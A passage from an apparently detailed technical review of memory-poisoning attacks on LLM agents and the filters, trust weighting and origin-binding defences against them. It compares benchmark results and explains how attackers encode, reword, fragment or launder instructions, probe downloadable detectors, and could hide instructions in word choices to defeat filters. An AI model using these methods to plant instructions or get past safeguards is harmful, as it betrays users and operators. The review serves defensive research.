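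Neither Karunanidhi nor Liu reports recall for encoded attacks separately. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and found that widely used agent benchmarks test only part of the range of injection techniques. They classify attacks by six properties, one of which is legibility to inspection, which includes disguised text. They also found that attacks usually combine several techniques, so a test that only encodes otherwise crude instructions may not show how a classifier handles text that is both encoded and reworded.

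Some filters use a language model to measure a text's perplexity, which is higher the less probable the text is under the model. Encoded passages tend to have high perplexity. Gao and colleagues tested such a filter on memory entries written in ordinary sentences. The standard version reduced the attacks' overall success rate only from 62.55% to 58.64%, while the agents' accuracy on clean tasks fell from 94.40% to 61.28%. A perplexity filter may be useful against encoding, but it would need calibration on the agent's own notes.

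### Reworded instructions

Model-based classifiers should have their greatest advantage here. The most direct test is MPBench, a memory-poisoning benchmark by Dash and colleagues that divides attacks by signal strength. A strong-signal attack contains recognisable cues, such as a command to remember something or the same claim repeated several times. A weak-signal attack is worded as a fact, a policy or a record of an earlier task, and the agent stores it because it seems useful.

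The researchers tested four defences against prompt injection. PIGuard is a fine-tuned classifier with 86 million parameters. DataFilter and CommandSans use trained models to remove instructions from incoming text. PromptArmor prompts a general model, here Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to find those instructions. They then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning.

| Defence | Recall, all attacks | Recall, strong signal | Recall, weak signal | False positive rate |
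|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

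PromptArmor did best, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter did worse than random blocking because it flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks.

In Dash and colleagues' tests, retraining helped every detector except PromptArmor. It cut CommandSans's false positive rate from 45% to under 9% while increasing its recall. It also raised PIGuard's recall on weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%, although PIGuard then produced more false positives and caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks. These gains fit Liu's finding that a classifier works best on the kind of text it was trained on. They are also more encouraging than Dash and colleagues' conclusion that retraining didn't meaningfully improve detection and that the weakness is structural.

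PromptArmor flagged 42.5% of the weak-signal attacks and 1% of the harmless texts, so the two groups must differ in some way that a model can detect, even though the researchers describe these attacks as semantically indistinguishable from legitimate content. The difference may come from how the researchers generated the attacks, using templates and the same Llama model that PromptArmor used. A human attacker's texts might not share it.

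The table is limited evidence about filters on agent memory for two other reasons. Most of the percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The defences also checked the incoming text before the agent turned it into a memory entry. A finished entry might contain less evidence of the attack, for the reasons given earlier about summaries.

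Gao and colleagues tested filters on the entries themselves. Besides single harmful entries and fragmented attacks, their benchmark includes dormant attacks, which take effect only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. Dormant attacks succeeded in 76.72% of cases without a defence. The small classifier PromptGuard reduced this to 35.11%, and an LLM judge reduced it to 19.23%. The two were almost equal on single, openly harmful entries, so the judge's advantage appeared only when the entry looked more like an ordinary note.

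Plain false statements remain out of reach for this kind of judge, as Karunanidhi's 360 false entries showed.

The judge models in these studies are mostly small or from 2024, and today's leading models may well recognise more reworded instructions. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma-4-26B, a 2026 model, could usually locate planted memory instructions in incoming documents. This is easier than judging a finished memory entry, because the document still contains the attacker's instruction to store something.

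### Fragmented instructions

Using a better model helps little if it checks each fragment separately. In Gao and colleagues' test, PromptGuard did little better than random blocking would. The LLM judge did better, but perhaps only because it also received a summary of the existing memory. Without this kind of context, earlier fragments can't affect the judge's verdict on a later one.

A classifier could instead check all the retrieved entries together, but fifteen retrieved exchanges would usually exceed the 512-token limit of small models. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens would miss the later entries. One that splits the text into segments and scores each separately could miss an instruction whose fragments fall in different segments. Overlapping segments help only when the fragments are near each other. An LLM judge can read the whole set at once, so it is more promising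 for this check.

### Attackers who adapt

All the recall figures above come from fixed sets of attacks. Liu expects all of them to be lower against an attacker who targets a particular detector, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which found that defences evaluated on fixed attacks fail against attacks adapted to them.

An attacker can get past a classifier without understanding how it works, simply by trying repeatedly. Even a filter that catches 93.2% of attacks, the best recall on indirect injection in Karunanidhi's benchmark, would let at least one of 50 independent attempts through 97% of the time (1 − 0.932⁵⁰). In practice, a classifier may repeatedly miss one style of attack and always catch another, and an attacker who notices this can succeed more often by using the style it misses.

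The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on access to the filter. Anyone can download detectors such as PIGuard and ProtectAI's, so an attacker can test wordings privately and send only one that passes. If the judge runs on the operator's servers, the attacker must submit each attempt to the system and then work out whether the agent stored it. The operator can log these attempts, limit how many entries one source may contribute, and hold back everything from a source after repeated blocks. Not telling untrusted sources why the filter blocked an entry also helps.

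This favours a private judge, or at least a detector fine-tuned on private data, but secrecy alone does not make either one safe. Many products use the same few underlying models, so wording that fools one product may also fool another.

Damianakis and Psounis compared public benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a competition in which participants adapted their attacks to the defences. They found that participants favoured techniques that the benchmarks test too little. Adaptive attacks take effort, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar competition achieved their goal.

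### The impossibility theorem and ordinary attacks

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that in some cases no efficient filter can work. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. For any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough, there are a source of harmful prompts and a language model that acts on them such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

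The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The version in the proof starts with a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a random number r. Solving the puzzle means squaring r again and again, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Cryptographers believe that someone who doesn't know the primes p and q has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra processors don't help. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

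A toy example uses p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 55 gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The shortcut reduces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modulo 40 to get 24, then computes 2²⁴ modulo 55, which is also 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the shortcut is still fast, but repeated squaring takes a long time.

In the proof, the solution to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted instruction. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among plausible next words. The harmful source replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, which also look random, so the resulting text reads like a harmless prompt. The special model recovers both from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that can't run for t steps can't detect that the prompt contains a hidden instruction.

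Two other theorems cover stronger filters, including any whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). In the other, the model has a public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption exists. Most cryptographers accept both assumptions, but both theorems also require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

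The theorems prove that certain language models exist for which filtering is impossible. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary model doesn't recover random numbers from a note's word choices or spend billions of steps on a hidden puzzle. The theorems don't show that filters fail against ordinary attacks, and they don't limit recall on the attacks in Karunanidhi's or Liu's tests. A filter could catch every injection written so far and still be unable to detect the special prompts in the proof.

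Ball and colleagues reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that once seemed a theoretical edge case but was used to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

The main theorem also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model it protects, so it doesn't apply if an operator uses a judge as capable as the agent's model. Using such a judge roughly doubles the compute needed to process each text. A weaker judge may still be sensible for short notes in plain language, with the stronger one reserved for text the weaker one can't interpret.

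The main theorem doesn't consider that an agent may summarise text before storing it in memory. Summarising would probably destroy the hidden instruction, which depends on the exact choice of words. Ball and colleagues do extend their result to filters that edit a prompt before passing it on, but only for kinds of editing that a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) could survive. They note that nobody can yet build a watermark that provably survives every edit that preserves the meaning.

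## How many legitimate memories do the filters block?

Useful memory entries are often phrased as commands, because people often teach an agent what to do and what to avoid. Nous Research's list of things Hermes should save includes "Don't use sudo for Docker commands." Other examples in that documentation are close to the subjects Hermes's scanner looks for. One records the user's monthly API key rotation, and another gives a test server's SSH port and the path to the key file. The scanner's patterns for credential theft and SSH back doors must allow these notes while blocking attacks that use much the same vocabulary.

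People who work on security will write more legitimate notes that the filters block than most users will, because a lesson about an injection bug or a company's list of forbidden commands may contain "ignore", "bypass" and "password".

A wrongly blocked entry is also easy to miss. When a chat filter refuses a message, the user notices and can rephrase it. If the scanner rejects an entry from Hermes's background review, the user may find out only when the agent repeats an old mistake.

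### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

The standard test for this problem is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, seeded with words typical of attacks. To find the words, they ranked vocabulary by frequency in a collection of ordinary requests and in a collection of prompt injections, then calculated the difference for each word w:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

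R_b is the word's rank in the harmless texts and R_m is its rank in the malicious ones, so a word that ranked 2,000th in the harmless texts and 50th in the malicious ones would score 1,950. GPT-4o-mini and three reviewers with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini used these to write 113 sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu then checked by hand that every sentence was harmless.

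Classifiers fail on such sentences because they learn a shortcut in training. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks, a model can label most training examples correctly from that word alone. Li and Liu traced this in ProtectAI's detector, which classified the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection. The detector gave "ignore" an extremely high attention weight, so the word dominated its processing of the sentence.

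In 2024 tests, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the NotInject sentences, ProtectAI's detector flagged 43%, and GPT-4o flagged 13%. LlamaGuard 3 flagged only one sentence, but it caught just 28% of real attacks.

To find and remove the shortcuts, Li and Liu trained their own classifier, InjecGuard, and gave it every token in its vocabulary one at a time. A single token can't express an instruction, so any token the model labelled as an attack had become a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around these tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%. A more conventional correction for shortcuts reduced false positives almost as much but cut the share of attacks caught to 66%.

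Some of the improvement may come from a similarity in style between the training and test sentences, which the same model wrote from the same kind of prompt. InjecGuard still flagged 14% of the harmless texts in two other collections. But the experiment shows that training a classifier on harmless uses of the suspicious words can remove many of its false positives without reducing recall.

### False positives in the write-path benchmark

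Karunanidhi's August 2026 benchmark includes NotInject and two collections of ordinary text. One is a sample from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers for training assistants. The other contains memory-like entries that Karunanidhi generated from templates.

| Configuration | NotInject (339 texts) | Dolly (750 texts) | Synthetic memory entries (750 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regular expressions | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
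| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| LLM Guard | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Aegis without its LLM judge | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis with either judge | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

On these figures, LLM judges add few false positives. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 12 of the 339 NotInject sentences, compared with five for the regular expressions, and neither flagged any ordinary text. The regular expressions had few false positives partly because they covered few patterns, and they caught none of the indirect injections.

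Results vary among small classifiers. The two DeBERTa detectors flagged more than 40% of the trigger-word sentences and about 4% of ordinary texts. Llama Prompt Guard 2 did far better than its predecessor had in 2024, but it missed every indirect injection in the same benchmark. NotInject has been public since October 2024, so the developers of later models may have trained on it or on similar sentences.

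Without an LLM judge, Karunanidhi's Aegis pipeline has 62.0% recall on indirect injection and a 1.5% false positive rate on trigger-word text. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, recall rises to 83.2%, but the false positive rate also rises, to 3.5%. In the abstract, Karunanidhi reports the 83.2% recall alongside the 1.5% false positive rate, though neither configuration achieves both.

He also takes the 42.8% to mean that the DeBERTa detectors would refuse roughly two in five harmless memories about security, which NotInject doesn't quite support. Li and Liu wrote its sentences to provoke errors, and the sentences cover daily life, programming, fiction and several languages. Many are questions to an assistant, a form that stored notes seldom take. Li and Liu also warn that the set may underestimate false positives in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. The synthetic entries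 have the opposite weakness. They come from templates and vary little, so a detector that passes one will probably pass hundreds of similar ones.

An agent's real rate depends on how many of its notes contain suspicious words. If that share is s, and the two kinds of text behave as they did in the benchmark,

false positive rate = s × (rate on NotInject) + (1 − s) × (rate on ordinary entries)

If 10% of an agent's legitimate notes contain trigger words, the formula implies that the DeBERTa detectors would flag 7.9% of all its legitimate notes, Llama Prompt Guard 2 would flag 0.65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 would flag 0.35%. If half the notes contain trigger words, as they might for a security team's agent, the DeBERTa detectors would flag 23% of all the notes and Claude Haiku 4.5 would flag 1.8%.

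The closest thing to a field test was a side effect of loading the LongMemEval chat histories into memory. Aegis blocked 109 of 124,462 conversation rounds (0.088%) as suspected credential leaks. These rounds discussed deployment settings and contained strings that looked like passwords. Karunanidhi counts them as errors, although they didn't affect the benchmark score because none came from a session that held the answer to a test question. The rate mainly reflects the fixed rules, because the rounds were private entries from a trusted channel, which normally skip the LLM judge.

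The average also doesn't show how unevenly the filters affect users. Most users never discuss deployment settings, but someone who does so every day could lose a noticeable share of their notes.

### How many alarms would be real?

Because harmful entries are rare, the benchmark's low false positive rates can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 writes are harmful. This share is an assumption, since none of the studies measures how often deployed agents receive poisoned entries. A filter with 83.2% recall catches about 83 of the 100. If it also flags 3.5% of the 99,900 legitimate writes, it raises about 3,500 false alarms, and its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is

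83 / (83 + 3,500) ≈ 2.3%

A false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms and a precision of 45%. Both rates come from Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5, the first on NotInject and the second on Dolly. The NotInject rate is a worst case because it describes an agent whose legitimate notes all contain a trigger word.

The result is just as sensitive to the assumed share of harmful writes:

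| Harmful writes per 100,000 | Precision at 3.5% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 89% |

A personal assistant that takes notes only from its owner's messages might belong in the top row. An agent that reads the open web all day could belong further down, especially if someone is targeting it. Recall affects precision much less. With 100 harmful writes and 3.5% false positives, a filter that caught every harmful write would raise precision only from 2.3% to 2.8%. For an operator whose reviewers have too many alarms to check, cutting the false positive rate helps more than catching the last few attacks.

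### What "no false positives" proves

Help Net Security reports no false positives for Agent Memory Guard on 15 benign samples, and Karamchandani and colleagues report none for SENTINEL on 326. A filter with true false positive rate p passes n independent samples without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

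p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 samples, p is 18%, so a filter that blocks nearly one in five legitimate entries could have had the same perfect score by luck. For 326 samples, p is 0.9%, and for the 750 ordinary texts in each of Karunanidhi's collections, it is 0.4%. A tester would need to run about 3,000 legitimate entries without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, the level at which nearly half the alarms in the earlier example were real.

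The security vendor Kiteworks, in a post also titled *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, took the result of zero blocked in 15 to mean that legitimate memory operations are "never blocked", but the sample is too small to support that claim.

The formula also assumes that the test samples resemble the memories the filter will check in use. If they don't, a larger sample won't help. Rahman and Kim's reconstruction of SENTINEL showed this when it rejected every genuine record written in the style of an audit log. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar failure in the researchers' own work. Their detector looks for poisoned memories that make an agent send data to an outsider, and it examines the sequence of operations rather than the text.

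They had first measured the detector's false positive rate on sessions that contained a poisoned memory but in which the agent had not leaked anything. In a follow-up, they used ordinary sessions with 13 models from commercial vendors and several open models. Each agent had to look up stored facts, such as a project deadline, and email its team about them. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email, even though a careful assistant should do this. Leaking stored data requires the same two operations and differs only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignores by design. Its false positive rate therefore depended on whether a model tended to look things up first, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, normally did.

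### Trust scores that block everything or miss the attack

The strictest possible filter is RejectAll, a control condition in Gao and colleagues' benchmark that rejects every memory update. It stops all poisoning but also blocks every legitimate new memory.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, reached that extreme by accident. They tested an agent that answers questions about patient records and uses one memory for all hospital staff. Attackers told it to look up one patient's data under another patient's number. As a defence, the system gave each entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and stored only those with high scores. The score depended on whether the agent's code looked safe and was relevant to the question, whether the answer was correct and whether the text matched known poisoning phrases.

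The researchers ran 101 attack queries against two versions of the system. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, 23 candidate entries reached the memory filter. It rejected all of them, with scores from 0 to 0.4, so the memory stayed empty. Only two of the 23 were attack queries, probably because an earlier check had stopped most of the others. The researchers confirm that the filter also rejected benign entries.

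With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the system evaluated 151 entries, rejecting 69 and accepting 82. Every accepted entry had the maximum score of 1.0, and 54 of the 82 were harmful. The paper doesn't report how many of the 69 rejected entries were legitimate. If each of the 101 attack queries produced exactly one candidate entry, the filter did little better than chance, rejecting 47 of 101 harmful entries (47% recall) and 22 of 50 legitimate ones (a 44% false positive rate).

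Sunil and colleagues conclude that such systems need a carefully calibrated threshold to avoid both blocking everything and missing subtle attacks. Their data suggest that calibration would not have been enough. In the second run, no entry scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range gives the same outcome. The harmful and legitimate entries that got through all had the same score, so no threshold could separate them. The two runs also used different models, not different thresholds, so they don't show what happens when an operator adjusts the threshold on one system. The researchers' other suggestion, to check redirected patient numbers against a database that nobody can alter, addresses the cause more directly.

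The test supplied the correct answers for comparison, which a real hospital could not do. Even with that advantage, two thirds of what was stored was harmful material that the score had failed to flag.

Where the scores do separate the two groups, an operator can set the threshold from a sample of legitimate entries. Deshmukh and Das did this for the LLM judge in MemShield, which checks retrieved entries in batches of four. They recorded the judge's highest suspicion score for each of 30 clean batches and chose a threshold that few of them exceeded. For N clean batches and a target rate α, the theory limits the judge's false positive rate on similar batches to

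α + 1/(N + 1) = 0.05 + 1/31 ≈ 8.2%

The whole system flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average, but more than 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations tested. One reason for these higher rates is that the limit applies to the average rather than to each combination. Another is presumably that the limit covers only the judge, while about 5% of clean batches exceed the threshold of the metadata check before it. Each combination also had only 30 clean batches, rather than the 200 or more that Deshmukh and Das recommend, so a single false alarm changes the measured rate by more than three percentage points.

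Calibration can't fix a judge that rates nearly everything as suspicious. Mistral 7B scored so many clean entries near 1.0 that the procedure set the threshold at 1.0, which is why the judge's recall was zero.

### Blocking, quarantining or asking the user

The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does with a flagged entry. Blocking is simple to operate, but the agent loses the note. In the example with 100 harmful writes, a false positive rate of 3.5% means 42 lost notes for every attack stopped. Blocking is then worthwhile only if storing a harmful entry would do at least 42 times as much damage as losing a legitimate one. That is plausible for a note about where to send payments, but not for one about code formatting. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the required ratio is only 1.2.

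Blocking legitimate entries could also make the agent easier to attack. In Sunil and colleagues' experiments without a defence, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was otherwise empty, but only about 7% of the time when it already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 53% to zero. The legitimate entries competed with the harmful ones for a place in the search results and gave the model correct examples to follow. The experiment used only one pair of patients, so the size of the effect may differ for other agents.

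When a filter flags a possible secret rather than a possible instruction, the system can often keep the rest of the note. Redacting the strings that looked like passwords would have preserved the rest of the 109 refused conversation rounds. NVIDIA's NemoClaw blocks the write but sends the agent an error listing the patterns it found, so the agent can save the note again without the secret. The same feedback would be risky for a suspected injection, because the agent might try to fix the note by rewording the attacker's text until it passed the filter.

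The agent can't use a quarantined entry until someone reviews it. A correction such as the one about `sudo` is much less useful if the agent repeats the mistake for a week while the entry waits. Nous Research advises users whose agent has forgotten something to check whether the entry is still waiting for approval. At ten seconds per entry, reviewing the alarms in the example would take about ten hours at the 3.5% rate and half an hour at 0.1%.

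Asking the user immediately avoids the delay, and the user is most likely to recognise a false preference. Hermes can ask during a command-line session, where entries are short enough to read in full, but it queues entries from messaging platforms and background reviews. Its approval setting covers every entry, so an agent that saves ten entries a day would ask 3,650 questions a year. If it asked only about entries that a filter flagged, false alarms would cause about 128 questions a year at the 3.5% rate and about four at 0.1%.

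Frequent false alarms probably make users' approval decisions worse. A user who has approved 40 harmless notes in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and Hermes offers a command that approves the whole queue at once. Users also can't judge every entry well. They know whether they prefer tabs, but they may not know whether a server address from a web page is genuine.

Agent Memory Guard, for example, lets operators assign a different action to each type of finding. Redaction suits suspected secrets, and asking the user immediately suits a flagged request they have just typed. Quarantining a suspicious entry that came from a web page while the user was away causes little disruption, because nobody is waiting for the agent to remember it.

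## What protects an agent when a harmful entry gets through?

After a harmful entry is stored, a system can still limit the damage by using information other than the entry's wording, such as which channel the entry came from and what the agent is about to do with it. The system can also ask the user or restore an earlier copy of the memory.

### Ranking trusted entries higher

Aegis, the memory system that Karunanidhi develops, favours entries from trusted channels when it searches the store. It ranks entries by a weighted sum. If the terms for age, past usefulness and other metadata are equal, the part that matters is

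score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question. Trust is a fixed number for each channel, such as 0 for untrusted web content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A genuine entry from the user therefore outranks a false one from the web as long as

similarity of false entry − similarity of genuine entry < (w_t × 0.7) / w_s

Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. In the experiment with plain false statements, the false entries reused the wording of the questions, so they scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence. The trust term was too small to make up the difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544.

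| Setting | Margin | Accuracy | False entries among those retrieved | Questions with a false entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 0 | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, higher trust weight | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

With the shipped weights, the agent answered two more of the 120 questions correctly, which could easily be chance (p = 0.80). With the higher trust weight, it answered 21 more correctly, a significant improvement, but it still got fewer than half of the questions right.

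The higher weight also has a serious drawback when useful information comes from an untrusted channel, as it often does for an agent that looks things up on the web. Karunanidhi tested this by labelling the genuine evidence as untrusted and adding no false entries. Adding the trust term reduced the agent's correct answers from 103 out of 120 to five, because the search returned none of the evidence. The agent said it couldn't answer in 96% of cases, so it rarely misled the user.

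The loss is so large because an untrusted entry starts with a penalty of 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, while even a perfect match adds only 0.45. A store of about 250 exchanges nearly always has enough trusted entries that match the question moderately well to fill all 15 places. Karunanidhi estimates that an agent with 10% of its evidence in untrusted entries would fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

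In a third test, he labelled 19% of the stored exchanges as untrusted, although they were harmless, and added the false entries again. The higher trust weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This is the best result for the method, but none of the harmless untrusted exchanges contained an answer, so removing them from the results could only help.

At the higher trust weight, false entries still made up 8.8% of what the search returned, or more than one entry per question, although Karunanidhi describes this setting as a filter that excludes all untrusted content. The search returned none of the honest entries from the same kind of channel, because the false entries were worded like the question and the honest ones were not. He concludes that no trust weight works in a sum like this, but he tested only two, with one search model.

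He suggests a quota instead, which would limit how many retrieved entries can come from untrusted channels while reserving some space for them. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this. Its effect would depend heavily on its size. False entries took three of the 15 places in the undefended test, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. A limit of one would have removed two of them, but the remaining place would probably still have gone to a false entry, because the false entries matched the question better than any genuine evidence did.

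Encoding, rewording or splitting an instruction can change the similarity term but not the trust term, because the instruction still arrives through the same channel. An encoded entry would probably match ordinary questions poorly, which hurts the attacker, whereas rewording an entry to resemble the question helps. Gao and colleagues' results showed that a lower ranking weakens split instructions the most.

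### Binding authority to an entry's origin

Provenance ranking works only if the labels are right. Louck argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that an attacker can "launder" an entry so that the system treats it as trusted. The agent may summarise a web page and store the summary as its own note. A trusted tool may return text that an outsider wrote. Or the attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the entries seem to confirm one another.

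Louck proposes recording an entry's origin when the agent writes it, and letting that origin determine what the entry can be used for. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support actions with consequences, such as payments. The agent's own notes can inform its answers, and untrusted content can't authorise anything. Anything the agent or a tool derives from untrusted content is also untrusted, so a summary of a web page has no more authority than the page.

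Suppose a web page gives a new bank account for a supplier, and the agent saves the number in a note. Weeks later the user asks the agent to pay the supplier. Before the payment goes out, a piece of ordinary software outside the model runs these checks:

1. Find the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. Check whether it came from untrusted memory. If not, allow the payment.
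3. If it did, look for at least two independent trusted sources that confirm the number, such as the company's supplier register and the bank. If both do, allow the payment.
4. Otherwise ask the user to authorise this particular payment, and block it if the user doesn't.

The user's authorisation covers one tool, one recipient and one amount, and it works only once. If the account number changes after the user has agreed, the authorisation is void.

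Louck supports the design with three results about a small formal model, using a program that checked every state the model can reach. Any defence that relies on an entry's content, or on a record of its derivation that laundering can break, lets some attack through. The system is also unsafe without a record of origin made at write time. With that record and the rule about confirmation, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a forbidden action.

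The model has only three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. Louck extends the safety result to larger systems with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand. The results also depend on several assumptions:

- The system labels every write correctly, from an authenticated channel.
- The attacker can't forge labels, break the cryptography or take over the channel through which the user authorises actions.
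- The sources that confirm a value are really independent.

The safety result follows largely from the model's design, which allows an action only if it meets the security condition. The check also establishes that no other step, such as paraphrasing an entry, can bypass this rule. The proof assumes that a real system can label its entries correctly.

Louck also tested the design on eight language models. "Lineage" in the table means a record of which earlier items an entry came from.

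| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Origin binding | 0% | 0% |

Origin binding did not block any legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed. The comparison is less informative about the other defences, because Louck wrote simplified versions of them. For example, Louck's version of information-flow control treats everything in memory as clean, so it was bound to fail.

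Without the confirmation rule, the agent completed 77% of its legitimate tasks instead of 96%, because it could no longer act on outside information. But when Louck assumed that an attacker controlled two independent sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time despite the rule. Requiring three sources stopped them again but would also mean more questions for the user.

An attacker gains nothing by encoding or rewording an entry, because its origin stays the same. Splitting may still work in some cases. If the agent pieces together an account number from several notes, no single note contains the number, and the software may not be able to tell where it came from. Louck acknowledges this and leaves it to future work. A cautious operator could treat every value as untrusted whenever any untrusted entry is in the context, but this would require many more confirmations.

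Microsoft found prefilled prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. These prompts would presumably get the user's full authority, because they arrive through the user's own channel. To prevent this, a system would have to detect that the text came from a link rather than from the user.

An existing agent may also need a new storage format. The memory format Nous Research documents for Hermes gives the model the text of each entry but no record of where it came from.

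### Tracking trust from one session to the next

Origin binding is a form of information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. A system of this kind labels data by trust level, keeps the labels attached as programs copy and combine the data, and restricts what low-trust data can influence. FIDES, one such published system for AI agents, keeps its labels only during a session. When Ahad and colleagues tested it with documents stored in one session and retrieved in the next, the label was lost in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

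The study's own version labels any document uploaded from outside as "external" when the system saves it, and stores the label with the document. When an agent later retrieves an external document, the software removes any instructions about which data fields to include, because the attacks in this study aimed to put customer or patient identifiers into reports. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks (97%).

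The label stays on an external document even if the instruction in it is encoded or reworded, but the removal step uses regular expressions, so it has the same weaknesses as other pattern scanners. Ahad and colleagues say that an attacker could reword the instruction to avoid the patterns. They add that a summary of an external document can lose the label and return as internal content, which is the laundering that Louck describes. Splitting the instruction over several documents might also defeat the patterns, although the study doesn't test this. The 97% therefore applies to attacks whose wording the patterns already covered.

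The defence also failed on some health records, even though the labels were intact. Ahad and colleagues explain that two of the models had learned from earlier reports in memory to include patient identifiers, and kept doing so after the software had removed the instruction. They attribute this to the models' large size, but one of the two, Mistral-7B, is smaller than a Llama model that did better.

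CaMeL takes a stricter approach to untrusted data. As Karunanidhi describes it, it separates the steps an agent carries out (the control flow) from the data those steps use. It also attaches permissions to individual values. If a user asks the agent to send a report to a client, the request fixes two steps, finding the client's address and sending the report. An untrusted note can supply an address, but it can't add a step that sends a second copy elsewhere. The permissions can also stop the agent from sending the report to an address that came from an untrusted note.

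This works against encoded, reworded and split instructions because the design can stop an instruction from changing the steps without recognising it. But with persistent memory, the system has to store the permissions with the data. If it saves an address without them and treats it as clean in the next session, an attacker can exploit the same weakness that Ahad and colleagues found in FIDES.

### Why limits on actions don't stop a false belief

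All of these designs restrict what an untrusted entry can make an agent do, but the false entry about the number of Spotify playlists changes only the agent's answer. When the user asks a question, the agent searches its memory as intended and gives the wrong number. Karunanidhi points out that controls like CaMeL's don't apply because the attack leaves the agent's steps unchanged.

Louck's design has the same limit. It lets untrusted entries influence answers, and in his tests they still did so at a high rate. The design does show where such information came from, and a user can more easily question an answer that cites "a web page saved in March" than one that gives no source.

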